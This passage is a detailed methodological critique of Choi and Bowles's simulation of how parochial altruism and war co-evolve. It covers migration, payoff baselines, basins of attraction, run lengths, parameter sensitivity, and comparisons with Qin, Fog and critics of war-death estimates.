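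The parents die, and the program puts a quarter of each group into a common pool and redistributes them at random. If the population averages 11 parochial altruists per group, migration moves groups with 16 and 6 to about 14.75 and 7.25. The gap shrinks from 10 to 7.5 in one generation, so large differences don't last unless something keeps renewing them. War renews some of them by making whole groups resemble the winners. Chance also creates differences between groups. When half the population are parochial altruists, two groups of 26 drawn at random differ by about three.

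### The payoff that everyone needs

The step that turns payoffs into chances of becoming a parent does not work as published, because payoffs can be negative and chances can't. An altruist who gets nothing from a peaceful meeting earns 0.02A − 0.01, which is negative whenever fewer than half of the group are altruists. In the weaker example group, a parochial altruist earns −0.003. The program must therefore add a baseline payoff for everyone or handle negative values in some other way. Neither the main text of the article nor the list of steps gives a baseline.

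The size of the baseline matters a great deal. After a peaceful meeting, parochial altruists are 62% of the stronger group. With no baseline, they would be only 21% of the parents, and a single peaceful generation would nearly erase the gain from a war. With a baseline of 1, they would be 61% of the parents, because a cost of 0.01 then lowers an agent's reproduction by only about 1%.

A baseline near 1 fits the published results. In a population without wars, mutation keeps producing altruists and parochials while selection removes them. With a baseline of 1, these forces balance at about 19% altruists and 12% parochials. Choi and Bowles report roughly 15% of each in their peaceful state. With no baseline, both would probably stay below 1%. Anyone rebuilding the model can check which baseline the original program used. Choi offers the code by email, and Bowles links to a version that readers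 can run in *artificial history*.

If the baseline is near 1, selection within groups is weak. Competition between groups has to overcome a 1% disadvantage from contributing, the loss of peacetime benefits and the risk of dying in battle. The risk of dying could be by far the largest, since each war kills 14% of the fighters.

### Peace and war as long-run states

Over a long run, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions and moves between them rarely but abruptly:

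| | Peaceful | Warlike |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists, and likewise parochials, at the stable point | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists, on average | 4% | two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | three-quarters |

The calculation with the baseline indicates that mutation produces most of the altruists in the peaceful state. Mutation also maintained a similar small amount of cooperation in Boyd's simulation.

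Both states last because of the peacetime payoffs. Suppose a share T of every group is tolerant. A meeting is then peaceful with probability T², and a peaceful meeting gives each tolerant agent 0.026T more than a parochial one. The average advantage of tolerance is therefore 0.026T³. At 85% tolerant this is 0.016, more than the cost of altruism. At 15% tolerant it is 0.00009, about 180 times smaller. The advantage is large only when most agents are already tolerant, so once parochialism is common, very little selection works against it.

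The figure of three-quarters of meetings being hostile in the warlike state is hard to reconcile with the published rule for hostility. If two-thirds of the population are parochial altruists, at most a third can be tolerant. Two groups with that composition would meet peacefully at most one time in nine, so at least 89% of meetings should be hostile. Only very large swings in the population's composition could bring the average down to 75%, and Choi and Bowles don't explain the difference. The numbers do agree in the peaceful state, where 24% hostile meetings imply that about 87% of agents are tolerant.

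Wars are most frequent when between 40% and 70% of the population are parochial altruists, the model's fighters, and become rarer above that. When nearly everyone is a fighter, nearly every meeting between groups can be hostile, but few lead to war, because war requires a difference in strength and most groups are about equally strong. For example, if every group consisted entirely of fighters or had none, two groups picked at random would differ half the time with half the groups made up of fighters, but only 18% of the time with 90%.

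### Why neither trait spreads alone

Without parochialism, altruists have no way to gain. There are no fighters, so there are no wars, and no group ever replaces another. Altruists lose 0.01 each generation to make their group richer, but every group produces 26 offspring however rich it is.

Parochialism without altruism does no better. Parochial non-altruists cause hostile meetings, but these can't become wars because nobody is willing to fight. The parochials miss the benefits of peace without conquering anyone. Their disadvantage shrinks as they become common, but only mutation and chance increase their numbers.

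A group can conquer others when the alleles for altruism and parochialism occur in the same agents. Choi and Bowles attribute this advantage to who meets whom. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so parochial altruists who win a war have mostly beaten a group with fewer of their own type. They take places mostly from the other three types, and the benefits go to a group with many parochial altruists. Something similar happens among tolerant non-altruists in peacetime, because groups that get on with each other usually both have many tolerant members.

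A parochial altruist raises its group's chance of winning, and so its own chances of surviving and of having offspring on conquered land. But Choi and Bowles find that in most states of the population, an agent who became a parochial altruist would lose on balance, and by more than c, the cost of contributing.

The example shows that this holds on average but not in every encounter. Suppose that the meeting is hostile and that one parochial non-altruist becomes a fighter. In the stronger group, that agent is worse off, because its chance of dying rises from zero to 6% while its expected number of replacement offspring stays at about 0.32, counting half an offspring for each parent. In the weaker group, one more fighter narrows the gap between the groups, which makes both war and defeat less likely. The agent's chance of dying falls from 26% to 22%, even after counting the danger of battle,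 so fighting a much stronger enemy is self-defence under these rules. The model's fighters are still altruists because such encounters are outweighed by others in which fighting leaves the fighter worse off.

### Who parents the replacements

Parochial altruism spreads mainly through the rule that the winners' offspring take the losers' places. If the survivors of each group refilled their own group instead, war would only reduce the number of parochial altruists, since fighters die on both sides. If the parents were drawn from a whole population with the same mix of types as the two example groups combined, the war would raise the number of parochial altruists in the two groups from 22 to about 24, compared with 28 under the published rule. Most of the gain under the published rule therefore comes from replacing the losers with the winners' offspring, and the rest comes from the death of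 a group with few fighters.

Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which surviving fighters from the winning group mate with the surviving losers. They lowered the multiplier for deaths among the losers from 2.5 to 2, so more losers survived. This version favoured parochial altruism more strongly because only fighters fathered the new generation in the conquered group. Their main results use the less favourable rule, under which free-riders in the winning group gain as much from victory as surviving fighters. That rule is fairer for a study of altruism, because rewarding fighters personally makes fighting less of a sacrifice.

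Both versions still assume that victory leads to reproduction in the losers' territory. Lehmann (2011) compared this reward mathematically with a different one in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*. In the model, agents have one trait that makes their group more likely to attack and another that makes it more likely to win. In one scenario, the winners' offspring take over some of the defeated group's places. In the other, the winners carry off resources and raise more offspring at home for one generation. A victory adds the same number of descendants in both scenarios, but selection for the two traits was stronger when winners repopulated the defeated group. The likely reason is the cancellation effect, since the extra offspring raised with captured resources grow up at home among their relatives.

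Evidence about real conflicts doesn't fit the model well. In the simulation, a lead of ten fighters is enough for a victory that kills almost everyone, but in New Guinea, some members of a destroyed group usually joined other groups, so its genes remained in the population.

### Groups that can't grow in peacetime

Choi and Bowles describe their fixed group size as quite unfavourable to altruism, which is true of altruism in general, but the rule also affects which kind of altruist can succeed. Two tolerant groups that trade and share risks with each other may earn several times as much as two hostile ones, yet each group still has 26 offspring. Peace affects which members of a group reproduce but not how many offspring the group has, whereas war can double a group's descendants in a single generation.

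Tolerant altruists might do much better if prosperous groups could grow, split or send out more migrants. The simulation can't test this because its groups can expand only by conquest, so its finding that altruism needs parochialism holds for those conditions. Choi and Bowles give evidence that peaceful exchange was also valuable to early humans.

The fixed size also means that the public good has almost no effect on who reproduces, because it reaches every member of the group equally and doesn't add to the number of offspring. With a baseline of 1, doubling b would change hardly anything. Altruists contribute to evolutionary success in this model through their willingness to fight. They share with their group only because the same allele controls both behaviours.

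The link between fighting and contributing to the public good is an assumption about genes, and the result changes when the two behaviours can evolve separately. *Ancestral War and the Evolutionary Origins of "Heroism"* describes simulations in which risking one's life for the group could evolve as a separate trait. War selected strongly for this trait, but only weakly for a general altruism that led agents both to fight and to make other sacrifices for their group. An agent who fights without contributing to the public good is just as useful in war and avoids the cost c. If Choi and Bowles's model had a third locus to separate the two behaviours, war would probably still produce brave fighters, but they might be no more generous within their group than anyone else. War therefore appears to explain everyday cooperation in large part because the model uses a single gene for altruism.

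### When hostility becomes war

The rule that evenly matched groups rarely fight also helps parochial altruists survive. When the stronger side has three more fighters, a hostile meeting leads to war 11.5% of the time, so each fighter runs a 1.6% risk of dying in battle. If every hostile meeting led to war, the risk would be 14%. A population in the warlike state would then lose a large share of its fighters each generation, mostly in wars that brought little or no territory. The rule describes raiders who attack when they outnumber their enemies reasonably well. It fits less well where groups misjudge each other's strength or fight because of an alliance or a grudge.

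Qin, Yi and colleagues (2014), in *Some Results on Ethnic Conflicts Based on Evolutionary Game Simulation*, rebuilt the model with several changes. They used 18 groups of 30 and started with a random mix of the four types. They also dropped the separate test for hostility, so the chance of conflict depended only on the difference in fighters, and they allowed the weaker side to win.

The two states still appeared. In one of their runs, between 78% and 94% of agents were tolerant, averaged over periods of 200 generations, and conflicts occurred at no more than 1.6% of the possible rate. In another, only 6% to 8% were tolerant and conflicts occurred at 23% to 38% of the possible rate. (The abstract describes the association between tolerance and conflict as positive, but it is negative in these results and in the rest of the paper.) The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the exact group sizes,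 on a weaker side that never wins, or on a population that starts out peaceful. However, Qin and colleagues didn't test the most important assumption, that winners parent the replacements, because they kept that rule in their runs.

They also removed every parochial agent from a warlike population. The conflict rate averaged 36% over the hundred generations before the removal and 20% over the hundred after, then returned to 35%. Their change to the rules may have made peace harder to keep. When a group of 26 with five parochial altruists and 21 tolerant members meets an entirely tolerant group, the chance of war is 3.7% under Choi and Bowles's rules, because the meeting must first turn hostile. With no test for hostility, it is 19%. Without the test, a few new parochial altruists can start conquering their neighbours almost at once, whereas in the original model they usually have to live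 through a long series of peaceful meetings in which tolerant agents do better.

### What the genes stand for

*The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans* (2014), a review of theories of parochial altruism, argues that simplifying assumptions limit how much such models can explain. Choi and Bowles acknowledged that their treatment of inheritance was a simplification. They concede that nobody has found the two genes, and that even if such alleles existed, they might not be able to produce behaviour as complex as helping others and taking part in deadly conflict.

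Choi and Bowles also restrict what the simulation implies about people today. Agents inherit their type from their parents and keep it for life, but teaching and experience can readily redirect or override human parochialism. They consider it essential to add learning from parents, other adults and peers before drawing conclusions about present-day behaviour. Learning would change how a population becomes warlike, as well as how fast it evolves. In their model, a tolerant population becomes warlike only when enough parochial altruists are born into or migrate to the same group, while people who learn from each other could switch between tolerance and parochialism within a generation.

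## Choosing the starting population and the length of the run

Choi and Bowles's model has two long-run states, one peaceful and one warlike. The published steps of the simulation begin with 520 tolerant non-altruists, a population very close to the peaceful state, and after a few hundred generations it would probably still be peaceful. Under the same rules and parameters, a run that began with 520 parochial altruists would probably still be warlike. Each long-run state has a basin of attraction, the set of starting populations from which the simulation moves towards it. If a model has several basins and the population rarely crosses between them, the result of a short run mostly reflects where it started.

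### Basins of attraction

In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice only if enough other members of the group cooperate too. Alexiou and Cooney solved their equations for a stag hunt with a threshold of 50%, starting with groups spread evenly from all defectors to all cooperators. Without competition between groups, half the groups ended up with only cooperators and half with only defectors, depending on which side of the threshold they started. With competition, cooperative groups took over. If every group had started with 40% cooperators, all of them would have ended in defection at any rate of competition, because none would have been above the threshold.

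The requirement is stricter when cooperators lose ground in every mixed group, as they do in the prisoner's dilemma. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) analyses groups without migration. When chance has little effect within the groups, cooperators win only if an appreciable share of groups start with a large majority of them. A population that starts with 50% cooperators may therefore end with cooperators winning or losing, depending on how they are spread among the groups.

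When a starting population is near the boundary between two basins of attraction, chance can affect which outcome it reaches. In the simulations in *How the competitive altruism leads to bistable homogeneous states of cooperation* (2011), the whole population ended up cooperating if two starting averages added up to more than one half, and defecting if they added up to less. When the sum was close to one half, either outcome was possible.

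A model without chance needs only one run from each starting population, so its outcomes can be mapped across the full range of mixtures. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (2026) follows a game with three strategies from 45,451 starting mixtures, spaced a third of a percentage point apart. All but one led to full cooperation, full defection or a stable mixture of two strategies. The exception was a population with a single strategy, which can't change without mutation. Running the equations for longer, or in smaller time steps, didn't change the outcome from any other starting point. A simulation that involves chance would need many runs from every point on such a grid, so modellers usually test only a few starting populations.

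### Four common starts

| Starting population | Question it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random genes | What does selection favour in a mixed population? | The mix depends on the genetic code |
| All selfish | Can cooperation arise from rare mutants? | A failure may only mean that the run was too short |
| All cooperative | Can cooperation survive once it exists? | The origin of cooperation remains unexplained |
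| One cooperative group among selfish ones | Can cooperation spread from group to group? | The first cooperative group is an assumption |

The mix of strategies in a random starting population depends on how the modeller encodes them, so a random start is not neutral. With a single gene for altruism, about half the agents begin as altruists. With Axelrod's lookup tables, tit for tat is so rare among random strings that a population of twenty almost never includes it at the start.

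A random start can also decide the outcome by accident. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, assigned equal numbers of altruists and selfish agents at random to isolated groups, which then grew according to their payoffs. Without mutation, altruists took over only in runs where at least one group happened to consist entirely of altruists. No free-rider could ever appear in such a group, so it eventually outgrew all the others. With m groups of n agents, the chance of getting at least one is about

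1 − [1 − (1/2)^n]^m

With 20 groups, this probability is over 99% for groups of two, 47% for groups of five and 2% for groups of ten. For groups of 26, as in the war model, it is about one in 3.4 million. When Cooper and Wallace gave agents a 1% chance of changing type at random, these takeovers disappeared.

The formula also shows how much a modeller assumes by putting a cooperative group into the starting population, as Boyd and colleagues did. In their model, copying makes groups of four uniform within a few periods, so a group of four punishers could easily arise without being put there, but a group of 256 could not. The choice of starting population can also reverse a conclusion, since conformity helped cooperation in Molleman's simulations only when one group was cooperative from the start.

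An all-selfish start is the most demanding test of how cooperation began, because every cooperator has to descend from a mutant. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* starts with agents who neither cooperate nor punish, and reports their behaviour only after a long initial period. An all-cooperative start tests whether cooperation is stable. Cooperation can pass one test and fail the other, so a modeller who wants to explain both its origin and its survival needs both starts.

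### Random and selfish starts in the war model

If both genes in Choi and Bowles's model start out random, a quarter of the agents are parochial altruists. A group of 26 then has 6.5 fighters on average, and two groups typically differ by about 2.5 fighters, or a tenth of a group's members. Half the agents are tolerant, so three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and about 7% of all meetings lead to war. With ten meetings per generation, a war in the first generation is slightly more likely than not.

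These early wars do little to spread parochial altruism. Suppose a group with 8 fighters defeats a group with 5, and the other three types are equally common in the winning group. About 1.8 of the 13 fighters die in battle, and the winners kill 29% of the losing group's survivors. Once the winners' offspring have replaced the dead, the two groups have about 12.4 fighters, fewer than before the war. In the earlier example, where 16 fighters faced 6, a victory raised the total from 22 to about 28. Random assignment makes most groups too similar for conquest to favour fighters, so the spread of fighters depends on the occasional very unequal pair or on differences between groups that build up later.

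The random start also puts altruism and parochialism at 50% each, halfway between the stable points at about 15% and 85%. Chance may therefore strongly influence which stable point the population reaches first.

A population of tolerant non-altruists has no fighters. Mutation gives two or three offspring per generation a random type, and a quarter of these are parochial altruists, so the first fighter usually appears within a generation or two. A lone fighter has almost no effect. Each of its group's meetings has a 1 in 26 chance of being hostile, and a hostile meeting has a 1 in 26 chance of becoming a war, so one meeting in 676 leads to war.

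Mutation therefore has to make both traits more common before wars become at all frequent. If the baseline payoff is 1, altruists need about 55 generations to get halfway to the 19% they would reach without wars, and about 190 to get within 10% of that level. Even in the peaceful state, groups have only about one fighter each. If the fighters are spread at random, about 1% of meetings lead to war, which is about one war every ten generations.

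### When to stop

The first section's example, with one group of 80% altruists and one of 20%, shows how much can depend on when a run ends. If the groups can grow without limit and never exchange members, the altruists' share of the whole population changes like this:

| Generation | Altruists |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 11 | 49% |

A modeller who stopped the run after five generations would conclude that altruism was spreading. By generation 11, the altruists' share is below its starting level, and it keeps falling towards zero. By then, even the first group is less than half altruist, so its faster growth no longer helps altruists.

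Many of Cooper and Wallace's runs had a similar rise and fall. The altruists' share dropped at first, because random groups differ too little, then rose above its starting level before it collapsed. Altruism could survive if the program mixed all the agents into new groups while the share was above that level, but not if it did so too early or too late. An early decline can also be misleading. In Axelrod's evolving populations, cooperation fell for ten or twenty generations before reciprocity reversed the decline.

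A model with two long-run states needs much longer runs. Choi and Bowles found that the shift from peace to war could take less than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, but they describe such shifts as infrequent, so far more time may pass before one begins. If shifts began once in 10,000 generations on average, a run of 1,000 generations would have a 90% chance of containing none. The chance would be 61% for a run of 5,000 generations and under 1% for one of 50,000, the run length given in their published steps.

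To depend less on waiting for a run to reach each state, they also did 10 runs of 5,000 generations from each of 100 starting states, which gave 5 million observations. They used these to estimate how likely the population was to move from each state to every other, and from that the expected direction of change at each combination of altruism and parochialism. The estimates showed the two stable points and a third, unstable point from which a small change can send the population towards either. A single long run would seldom visit the states between the stable points, so it would provide little information about the boundary.

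A map of this kind leaves out some of what determines the next step. Suppose half the agents have the gene for altruism and half have the gene for parochialism. If the two genes are independent, a quarter of the agents are fighters and most groups are similar. If half the groups consist of parochial altruists and the other half of tolerant non-altruists, the overall percentages are the same, but half the agents are fighters and many wars end in extermination. The arrow at that point on the map is an average over the arrangements that occurred in the runs.

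*Untangling altruism and parochialism* describes the model as predicting that populations oscillate between peace and war over long periods, but the shifts depend on chance and don't follow a regular cycle. A run of 50,000 generations, at 25 years each, covers 1.25 million years. The late Pleistocene, which Choi and Bowles date from about 125,000 to 10,000 years ago, lasted only about 4,600 generations. The share of time that the simulation spends at war is therefore a poor guide to what any one population would have experienced. If shifts are as rare as in the example above, most populations would have spent the whole late Pleistocene in the state in which they began.

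### Pushing a population out of its basin

Qin and colleagues got both peaceful and warlike runs from their version of the model with the same parameters, and they tried to move it from war to peace. As the previous section described, removing every parochial agent reduced conflict only temporarily. Making more of the population tolerant did even less. The conflict rate fell from 37% to 35% when an extra 40% were made tolerant, and from 39% to 34% when an extra 60% were.

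It is hard to say how much of these changes the interventions caused. In the warlike run without any intervention, the average conflict rate over 200 generations varied between 23% and 38%. Removing every parochial agent must have stopped conflict for a while, since it left no fighters, but the average of 20% over the next hundred generations is only slightly below this range. The smaller changes are well within it. Comparing many runs with each intervention to runs without it would show its average effect.

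One likely reason for the rebound is that the removal changed only one of the two traits. In Choi and Bowles's peaceful state, about 15% of agents are altruists. A warlike population that loses its parochials may still have a large majority of altruists, so nearly every new parochial mutant is also a fighter. If altruists leave 3% fewer offspring than other agents, their share takes about 115 generations to fall from 85% to 15%, and conflict had returned before then.

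Qin and colleagues also repeated the conversions at regular intervals. These are the ranges of the averages over five successive periods of 200 generations:

| Conversion | Tolerant agents | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every 200 generations | 26–38% | 32–37% |
| An extra 40% every 50 generations | 36–56% | 24–31% |
| An extra 60% every 50 generations | 95–97% | 0.1–0.5% |

Converting 50% more agents at the same interval reduced conflict from about a quarter of the possible rate to almost nothing. This sharp drop suggests that the larger conversions pushed the population into the peaceful basin. They may also have kept parochials rare for long enough for altruism to decline. Stopping the conversions would test this, because the population should stay peaceful if it has changed basins and become warlike again if only the conversions were suppressing conflict. Qin and colleagues don't report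 such a test, and they conclude that efforts to promote tolerance have to be persistent.

### How many runs are enough

Axelrod found strategies substantially better than tit for tat in 11 of his 40 runs against fixed opponents. If the true frequency is 11 in 40, five runs would miss them all with probability

(29/40)^5 = 0.20

or one time in five. Ten runs would miss them 4% of the time. The frequency itself is uncertain, since 11 successes in 40 runs are compatible with anything from about 16% to 43%. At 16%, five runs would miss the better strategies 42% of the time.

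The number of runs needed depends on the rarest outcome that would matter. To have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome at least once, a modeller needs a number of runs roughly equal to three divided by the outcome's frequency. That is about 30 runs for an outcome with a frequency of 10% and 60 for one with a frequency of 5%. If an outcome never appears in 40 runs, its frequency could still be up to about 7%. Cooper and Wallace did 1,000 runs for each combination of parameters, enough to check that the number of altruist takeovers matched their formula.

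Generations within a run can't replace separate runs. A population that stays in the warlike basin for 5,000 generations provides 5,000 observations of conditions in that basin, but only one of which basin it entered from its starting point. A run with many shifts into and out of that basin can provide both kinds of observation.

Averaging over runs can also hide how individual runs end. Suppose half the runs end with 15% altruists and half with 85%. The average is 50%, a level the simulation may pass through only briefly. If a rule change raises the average to 57%, altruists may have become slightly more common in every run, or 60% of runs instead of 50% may now end in the warlike state. These cases need different explanations, but the average can't distinguish them.

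Real evolution gives researchers fewer runs to study than a simulation does. Axelrod notes that a field biologist might have essentially one gene pool to study, and so might never discover that a better strategy was possible. Human history has the same limitation. The appearance of warlike cooperators in our past would be compatible with a model that produces them in a quarter of its runs, but also with one that produces them in every run.

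### A procedure for starts and runs

The following steps would reveal most of these problems in a model of group selection:

1. Start from opposite ends. In the war model these could be all tolerant non-altruists and all parochial altruists, with a random mixture as a third start. Efferson and colleagues used three starting conditions in their model of the experiment in Papua New Guinea. For at least one overall mix of types, compare a start that spreads them evenly over the groups with one that concentrates each type in separate groups.
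2. Lengthen the runs until the opposite starts lead to the same long-run distribution of states. If they still differ at the longest practical length, report them separately and say how often a population crossed from one state to the other.
3. Discard the early period before calculating long-run averages, but publish the full course of some runs. In the war model's peaceful state, mutation alone needs about 200 generations to bring altruism near its usual level, so the discarded part should be longer than that. If the question is how quickly cooperation could have arisen, the early period is the result and has to stay in.
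4. Choose the number of runs from the rarest outcome that would change the conclusion, and use new random numbers for each run. Vary the starting population separately from the parameters. Sotnik (2021), in *Multilevel Group Selection I*, found that the initial share of contributors affected the final outcomes but not the size of the parameter regions that led to extinction, persistence or full adoption.
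5. Report the full distribution of outcomes. For a model with two basins, this means the number of runs that ended in each, the spread within each and the times at which populations crossed. Choi and Bowles's chart of the time spent at each combination of altruism and parochialism does part of this, with tall bars near the two stable states and little in between.

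## Testing how far results depend on the parameters

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's results change when the modeller changes its parameters or rules. Choi and Bowles's standard values include groups of 26 and a migration rate of 25%, and nobody knows either number exactly for early humans. This uncertainty matters little if altruism and war evolve together across the whole plausible range of values. If they do so only in a small part of that range, applying the model to early humans requires evidence that their actual values fell within that part.

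### Why group size and migration matter most

Competition between groups can act only on differences between them. For a gene under no selection, chance keeps creating such differences and migration keeps reducing them. With groups of n members and a migration rate of m, the two processes balance at

F_ST = (1 − m)² / (n − (n − 1)(1 − m)²)

To see where this comes from, take two members of the same group. Neither has migrated with probability (1 − m)². In that case, they inherited the gene from the same parent with probability 1/n. Otherwise they inherited it from two different members of the previous generation, who were as similar to each other as any two members of a group. If F stands for that similarity, and it no longer changes between generations, then

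F = (1 − m)² × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)F]

Solving for F gives the formula. F compares different members of a group, so it equals 0 when agents mix completely at random. The measure used earlier with the Price equation also compares each agent with itself, so it gave 1/n under random mixing.

| Group size | m = 1% | m = 5% | m = 10% | m = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.047 |
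| 100 | 0.33 | 0.085 | 0.041 | 0.013 |

Choi and Bowles's standard values give an F_ST of 0.047. Under the rule that F_ST must exceed c/b, simple altruism towards other group members would need a benefit 21 times its cost. The required ratio would be about 7 with a migration rate of 10%, and about 79 with groups of 100 and the original migration rate.

When migration is low, F_ST depends almost entirely on n × m, the number of migrants a group receives per generation. One migrant per generation gives an F_ST of about 0.3, whether the group has 10 members or 100. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) describes a widespread claim that altruism can't survive when the number of migrants is well above 1. The war model has 6.5 migrants per group per generation. The paper attributes the claim to a few particular models and too much attention to the public goods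 game, in which each extra altruist adds the same amount. But in the war model, a lead of ten fighters is almost five times as dangerous to the weaker side as a lead of five, so a few very unequal pairs of groups can matter more than the average difference.

Group size and migration still have a large effect there. Suppose that a single unselected gene makes half the population fighters. The formula then gives the typical gap between two groups, and the rules of the war model give the chance that a hostile meeting kills a non-fighter in the weaker group:

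| Group size and migration | Average gap in the share of fighters | Chance that a non-fighter in the weaker group dies |
|---|---|---|
| 26, 10% | 24 points | 13% |
| 26, 25% | 16 points | 6.5% |
| 100, 25% | 8 points | 1.6% |

Going from groups of 26 to groups of 100 reduces this risk by three-quarters, although no rule of war has changed.

### What Choi and Bowles found

Choi and Bowles found the same dependence in their simulation. Larger groups and more migration both reduced the share of parochial altruists and the number of deaths in war. Groups that are more alike fight fewer wars, and a war between them changes the next generation less.

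Killing more of the losing side's civilians had the opposite effect and favoured parochial altruists. In the earlier example of 16 fighters against 6, a victory raises the total number of fighters from 22 to about 28. If the multiplier for deaths among the losers is 1 instead of 2.5, most of the losers survive and the total rises only to about 24.

As the death rate among fighters increased, war deaths first rose and then fell, because very deadly battles left few parochial altruists to fight the next war. In the same example, if half the fighters on each side die instead of 14%, even a victory reduces the number of fighters from 22 to about 21.

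Plausible changes in the cost and benefit of altruism made little difference to the results. A baseline payoff close to 1 would explain this, so the small effect may reflect how weak the model makes selection within groups more than how costly altruism was for early humans. Also varying the baseline could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Fog's simulations

Agner Fog, who began simulating group selection in the late 1980s, came to the opposite conclusion about humans. Fog (2026), in *Simulation of group selection models*, tested several mechanisms with different sets of parameters and mapped which combinations led to all altruists, all egoists or a stable mixture. Fog, in *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, describes how each mechanism works:

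| Model | What favours altruism |
|---|---|
| Island | The number of altruists affects a group's risk of dying out |
| Selective migration | Groups with many altruists are more fertile and send out more emigrants |
| Selective dispersal | The share of altruists affects a group's chance of colonising an empty island |
| Haystack | Groups with many altruists add more members to a population that mixes every season |
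| Outsider exclusion | A second gene makes group members keep outsiders from entering |
| Conformity | A second gene lowers the fitness of egoists where altruists are the majority |
| Altruistic punishment | Members with a certain gene punish egoists |
| Group territories | Groups with many altruists conquer land from their neighbours |

Fog found that altruism overcame selection within groups only under very restrictive conditions. Ants and other insects with sterile workers meet these conditions, as do some parasites and a few other species, but early humans probably didn't. Fog concludes that human altruism must have involved cultural mechanisms such as norms, rewards, punishment, reputation and leadership.

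One of Fog's simulations supports the emphasis on migration. In a population of insect nests, a gene for altruism repeatedly appears and dies out. A gene for excluding outsiders becomes common in some nests by chance and then spreads, even if it brings no other benefit, because it keeps competing genes out. Altruism spreads widely only where exclusion is already common. In the formula, exclusion corresponds to a lower migration rate. For groups of 26, reducing that rate from 25% to 1% would raise F_ST from 0.05 to 0.65.

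The territory model is the closest to Choi and Bowles's. In one demonstration, a group of altruists conquers its neighbours, grows, splits and eventually fills the map. Fog acknowledges that this result required unrealistic parameter values. Fog considers this mechanism more realistic and effective than those in earlier models, so its failure under realistic conditions counts against genetic explanations of war in general. But Fog overstates the case in writing that all quantitative models reject a role for group selection in human evolution, because Choi and Bowles's model is quantitative and supports such a role.

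### Why the two studies disagree

Several rules differ between the war model and Fog's territory model:

| | Choi and Bowles | Fog's territory model |
|---|---|---|
| Who fights | Agents with genes for both altruism and parochialism | Agents with a gene for altruism |
| Opponent | Any other group | A neighbouring group |
| What makes a group strong | Its share of fighters | Its share of altruists and its size |
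| What the losers lose | Up to all their members | Part of their land |
| Who fills the gap | Offspring of the winners | Each group grows or shrinks to fit its land |
| Group size | Fixed | Depends on territory, with splitting |
| Benefits of peace | Tolerant agents gain from friendly groups | None |

What happens to the losers probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose again that the groups have 16 and 6 fighters, and that the stronger one conquers a tenth of the other's land. If group sizes adjust to territory, the groups will have 28.6 and 23.4 members on average. With the same mix of types in each, the total number of fighters rises from 22 to 23, before counting deaths in battle. Under Choi and Bowles's rule, it rises to 28. A group that wins land in small pieces needs many victories for the same change, and meanwhile selection and migration reduce its share of altruists.

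Letting size count towards strength also weakens the link between altruism and victory, since a large group with few altruists may beat a small group with many. Other differences favour altruism in Fog's model. Its groups can grow and split, which Choi and Bowles did not allow, and they don't have to give up any benefits of peace to fight.

Running both sets of rules with the same group size, migration rate and cost of fighting would show how much each difference matters. Fog's program is open source, so a researcher could add Choi and Bowles's replacement rule to it. If altruists then took over at 26 members and 25% migration, the replacement rule would explain the disagreement. If they still died out, the next thing to check would be the cost of altruism, because selection against altruists in the war model is probably very weak outside battle.

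Fog (2017), in *Discussion and Conclusion*, offers a rival explanation for war, arguing that people evolved a tendency to support strong leaders in times of danger. Such a leader can reward brave fighters and punish cowards, so fighting no longer requires altruism. The Turkana similarly punish cowardice in raids. The explanation is plausible, but we would still need to explain why people support the leader, and Fog's territory results don't settle that.

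### Which values are realistic

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a group. Choi and Bowles modelled coalitions of three bands, but they also mention a battle between two coalitions of Aboriginal Australians that involved around 700 combatants. At a migration rate of 25%, the formula gives very different results for the three kinds of group:

| Group | Members of one generation | F_ST |
|---|---|---|
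| Single band | 9 | 0.125 |
| Coalition of three bands | 26 | 0.047 |
| One side in the Australian battle | 350 | 0.004 |

The last figure is probably too low, because people who move between bands often stay inside the same large coalition. Even so, a modeller can't combine genetic differences between small bands with wars between large coalitions, because both have to describe the same unit.

The migration rate raises a similar problem, because the simulation applies the same rate to every group in every generation. *The evolution of group size and kin structure in complex societies* criticises most models of kin structure for assuming free entry, in which any outsider can take a vacancy. Real groups may refuse newcomers, and if warlike groups are harder to enter, migration falls as parochialism spreads. The model would then underestimate how long differences between warlike groups last.

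Genetic data provide another estimate of the differences between groups. In 2006 Bowles put F_ST between hunter-gatherer groups at about 0.08, higher than the 0.047 implied by the war model's standard values. Groups of 26 would reach 0.08 with a migration rate of about 17%. Bowles concluded that deadly competition between such groups could have made altruism evolve, helped by customs such as food sharing and monogamy, which reduce differences in reproduction within a group.

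Kevin Langergraber and colleagues disputed the estimate of genetic differences between human groups in 2011. They chose a sample of groups meant to avoid problems with the earlier data, and found differences that were smaller than the earlier estimate and no larger than those between chimpanzee groups. They argued that something else must explain why humans cooperate so much more than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees also kill members of other groups. Akdeniz and van Veelen showed that even an accurate estimate makes altruism look too easy to evolve if groups mostly fight their neighbours.

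Estimates of deaths in war are just as contested. In the warlike state of Choi and Bowles's simulation, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. Bowles had earlier used archaeological and ethnographic evidence to estimate a rate more than three times as high, so he and Choi conclude that their results don't depend on an implausible amount of killing. In 2009 Bowles combined data from burial sites with reports on hunter-gatherers and estimated that war caused about 14% of deaths on average.

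Critics doubt that these sites and societies represent early humans. In 2013, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined killings in 21 mobile forager societies. Lone individuals committed more than half of them, and almost two-thirds came from accidents, personal motives, disputes between families or executions within the group. Fry and Söderberg classified only a minority as war. If they are right about early foragers, the gap that Choi and Bowles rely on could shrink or disappear.

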